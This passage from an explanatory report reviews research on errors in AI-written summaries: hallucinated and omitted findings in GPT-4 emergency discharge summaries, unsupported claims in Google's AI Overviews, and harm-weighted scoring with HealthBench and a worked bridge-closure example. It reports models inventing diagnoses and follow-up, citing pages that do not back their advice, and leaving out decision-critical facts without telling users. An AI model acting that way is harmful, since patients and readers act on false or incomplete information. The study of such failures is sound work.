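How often readers meet such errors depends on the model, the documents and the checker. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Williams, Bains and colleagues, 2025) used doctors' notes from 100 randomly chosen adult visits to an emergency department in San Francisco. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each turned every note into a discharge summary. Both versions date from June 2023, so the results describe models that are now several generations old. Two emergency physicians in training checked each summary against the note.

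| Summaries with at least one | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy (the note contradicts it) | 36% | 10% |
| Hallucination (the note does not contain it) | 64% | 42% |
| Omission of relevant information | 50% | 47% |
| No errors of any kind | 10% | 33% |

By Ji and colleagues' definition, the inaccuracies are intrinsic hallucinations and the others are extrinsic. GPT-4 did much better than its predecessor on both, but hardly better on omissions. It most often left out findings from the physical examination, such as a cut or a heart murmur.

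The 42% figure probably overstates the rate in a working hospital, because software had removed some words from the notes to protect patients' privacy before the models saw them. In 15 of the 48 hallucinations that reviewers recorded for GPT-4, it had filled one of these gaps, for instance with "headache". Most of the others concerned the patient's next steps. In 11 cases the summary gave details of specialist follow-up that nobody had arranged, and in seven it invented advice on when to return to the department.

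### Error rates in search results

Many people read the AI Overviews that Google places above its search results. A version of Google's Gemini model writes them and cites web pages as their basis. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) submitted trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and collected 7,583 Overviews. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split these into 98,020 atomic claims and compared each claim with the full text of the cited pages.

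The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. Overviews averaged 1.4 unsupported claims each, though 42% had none. Most of the unsupported claims appeared in no cited page (7.0% of all claims). A cited page contradicted another 2.7%, and the cited pages disagreed with each other on the remaining 1.4%. One overview described the Artemis II mission as orbiting the Moon, while the cited pages described a loop around it without entering orbit.

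The true rate could be lower. The researchers did not collect pages from social media and video sites, so any claim that came only from such a page looked unsupported. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also changed between the search and the check, which made some correct claims look wrong.

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, got a much worse result for health questions in September 2026.

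| | Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | Trending searches on 19 topics | 3,611 realistic health questions |
| Checker | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | HallOumi, a smaller model trained to check claims |
| Evidence for each claim | Every page the overview cites | The pages cited for that statement |
| Supported | 89.0% | 56.7%, after correction for the checker's errors |

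The 56.7% has a wide confidence interval, from 45% to 69%, because the correction rests on only 100 statements that people checked. In the earlier study, 94.8% of the claims in health overviews had support, so topic alone does not explain the difference, although there were only 74 of those overviews. The health questions in the later study were longer and more clinical, and a statement is less likely to count as supported when the checker looks only at the pages cited for it. A reader who clicks on the citation beside a statement also sees only the cited pages.

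Agnoli and colleagues also graded the overviews using HealthBench, an OpenAI test set that pairs each question with grading criteria written by physicians. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Missing content accounted for 89% of the accuracy points they lost, and stated errors for 11%. Brevity explains some of this, because the overviews averaged 283 words and the physicians had written their criteria for slightly longer answers.

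The models of late 2026 still omit a lot when the circumstances encourage it. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested answers to questions, not summaries of documents. Each assistant had a stored note that the user was anxious and liked short answers, and the user asked it to keep things simple. Decision-critical information was missing at rates ranging from 0.23 for Anthropic's Haiku to 0.68 for Gemini, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna at 0.26. The test was designed to provoke omissions, so these are not everyday rates.

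### Harmless and dangerous errors

An error rate counts every error equally, however serious. Williams and colleagues therefore had a senior emergency physician score each error in GPT-4's summaries for potential harm, from 0 (none) to 7 (death). The average score was 0.57. Inaccuracies averaged 0.70, omissions 0.67 and hallucinations 0.42, so omissions scored about 1.6 times as high as hallucinations.

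Three errors scored 4 or more, where 4 means potential permanent harm. One summary omitted that staff had activated the hospital's emergency stroke response, and another omitted the measured pressure inside the patient's eye. The worst error, which scored 6, was a hallucination. Privacy software had removed some words from the note, and the model filled the gap with vertigo, "likely due to a stroke", when the patient had a migraine.

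The average score depends heavily on a few errors like these. The 48 hallucinations have a total score of about 20, and the invented stroke accounts for 6 of that. Without it, their average would fall from 0.42 to about 0.30. The ratio between omissions and hallucinations is equally fragile, because it comes from one physician's scores for one model.

Adding up such scores also treats seven errors that might each cause mild anxiety as equal to one that might kill, since both total 7. The scale ranks harms by severity, but an error that might kill is far more than seven times as bad as one that might cause mild anxiety. A metric that adds the scores should use a steeper scale or report the worst error separately.

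HealthBench uses a workable format in which physicians gave each criterion between −10 and 10 points. For example, an answer might gain 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections and lose 8 for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after a missed one. The score is the points earned divided by the highest possible total. An answer therefore earns no points for facts it omits, loses points for dangerous errors, and is not penalized for harmless additions.

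Suppose someone writes such a list for drivers who read about the Eastmere bridge. A summary earns 8 points for mentioning the closure, 4 for its start in March, 2 for its six-month length and 1 for the ferry, for a maximum of 15. It loses 3 points for giving the wrong length and 10 for claiming that cars can still cross. The table compares this score with the share of the summary's claims that the article supports.

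| Summary | Supported claims | Score by points |
|---|---|---|
| The ferry only | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Closure in March for two months | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Closure of the 1931 bridge in March for six months | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| All four facts, plus "cars can still cross" | 0.80 | 0.33 |

The best-supported summary is the least useful to a driver, and the one with the second-best support could send a driver to a closed bridge. The true date lowers the third summary's support score by a quarter but doesn't reduce its points.

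Corr-F weights facts using a reference, without separately accounting for danger, and it tends to undervalue content that the source mentions only briefly. An eye pressure reading is a single number in a clinical note, and the notes in the emergency study were typically about 800 words long. A metric for clinical summaries would have to weight such a fact by the harm that omitting it could cause.

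The penalties are harder to set than the rewards, because someone has to anticipate each dangerous error. Where the physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of the AI Overviews made at least one such claim. One example was advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. A general check for false statements passed 93.4% of the overviews to which it applied, but 28% of those still made a claim that the physicians had named. Checks for specific errors find more than a general check does, but they miss errors that nobody foresaw.

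### Whether showing the evidence helps

Readers may not check a summary even when it comes with its sources. AI Overviews provide their sources, but Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery cite a randomised field experiment in which the overviews cut clicks on ordinary search results by 38%. Agnoli and colleagues cite research that people rarely check an overview against its sources, and that they trust a language model's answer more when it carries citations.

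That extra trust would be reasonable if citations went with better answers, but among the health overviews they did not. The share of an overview's statements supported by its cited pages had a rank correlation of 0.01 with the overview's score for accuracy and completeness. Overviews with citations scored 39.2%, and those without scored 40.4%. On short questions there was a correlation, but it was only 0.06. The checker's mistakes would make any real link look weaker, so these results do not rule one out. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini may rely mainly on what it learned in training, or may write the answer first and look for matching pages afterwards.

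One parent got advice from an overview to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the cited pages contained that advice. Anyone who opened the pages would have seen this, but to other readers the citations made the advice look better supported than it was.

Asking readers to do some checking worked better. In the police study, Spearing and colleagues tested two safeguards: having people actively look for errors in the AI-generated report, and showing them footage from an officer's body camera. Both were largely effective at reducing the effects of the misinformation. A conference poster by the same team, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), describes the protection as partial. Both safeguards also take time, which reduces the time a summary saves.

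Displaying a confidence score or an "AI-generated" label takes less effort from readers, but it may not help much. *First Impressions* argues that these features are designed to reduce excessive trust, whereas its participants were already sceptical and did not realise how much the summaries had influenced them. It suggests prompting people to reflect on that influence instead, but did not test this. Readers could also misinterpret a score. In the Eastmere table, the summary that leaves out the closure would get the label "100% of claims supported".

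Source passages have the same limitation, because an omitted fact has no summary sentence to show a passage beside. A program can at least warn that something is missing. In *Remembered as Brief*, a one-line instruction to the models cut the rate of undisclosed omissions to between 0.02 and 0.08 for every model, including a drop from 0.54 to 0.05 for Gemini. But users mostly learned that something was missing without learning what it was, because the rate of missing information fell only from 0.68 to 0.58 for Gemini and did not fall at all for GPT-5.6 Luna.

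Telling a chatbot to be accurate can make its summaries less accurate. PsyPost's *AI chatbots often misrepresent scientific studies and newer models may be worse* reports a test in which chatbots summarised research findings. They were nearly twice as likely to turn a finding into a broad generalisation when the prompt told them to avoid inaccuracies as when it simply asked for a summary.

In *Remembered as Brief*, the model restored missing content by first listing the points the user had to know, without seeing the user's profile, and only then writing the simple answer. This list does the same job as the key facts behind a completeness score, except that the model writes it before the answer.
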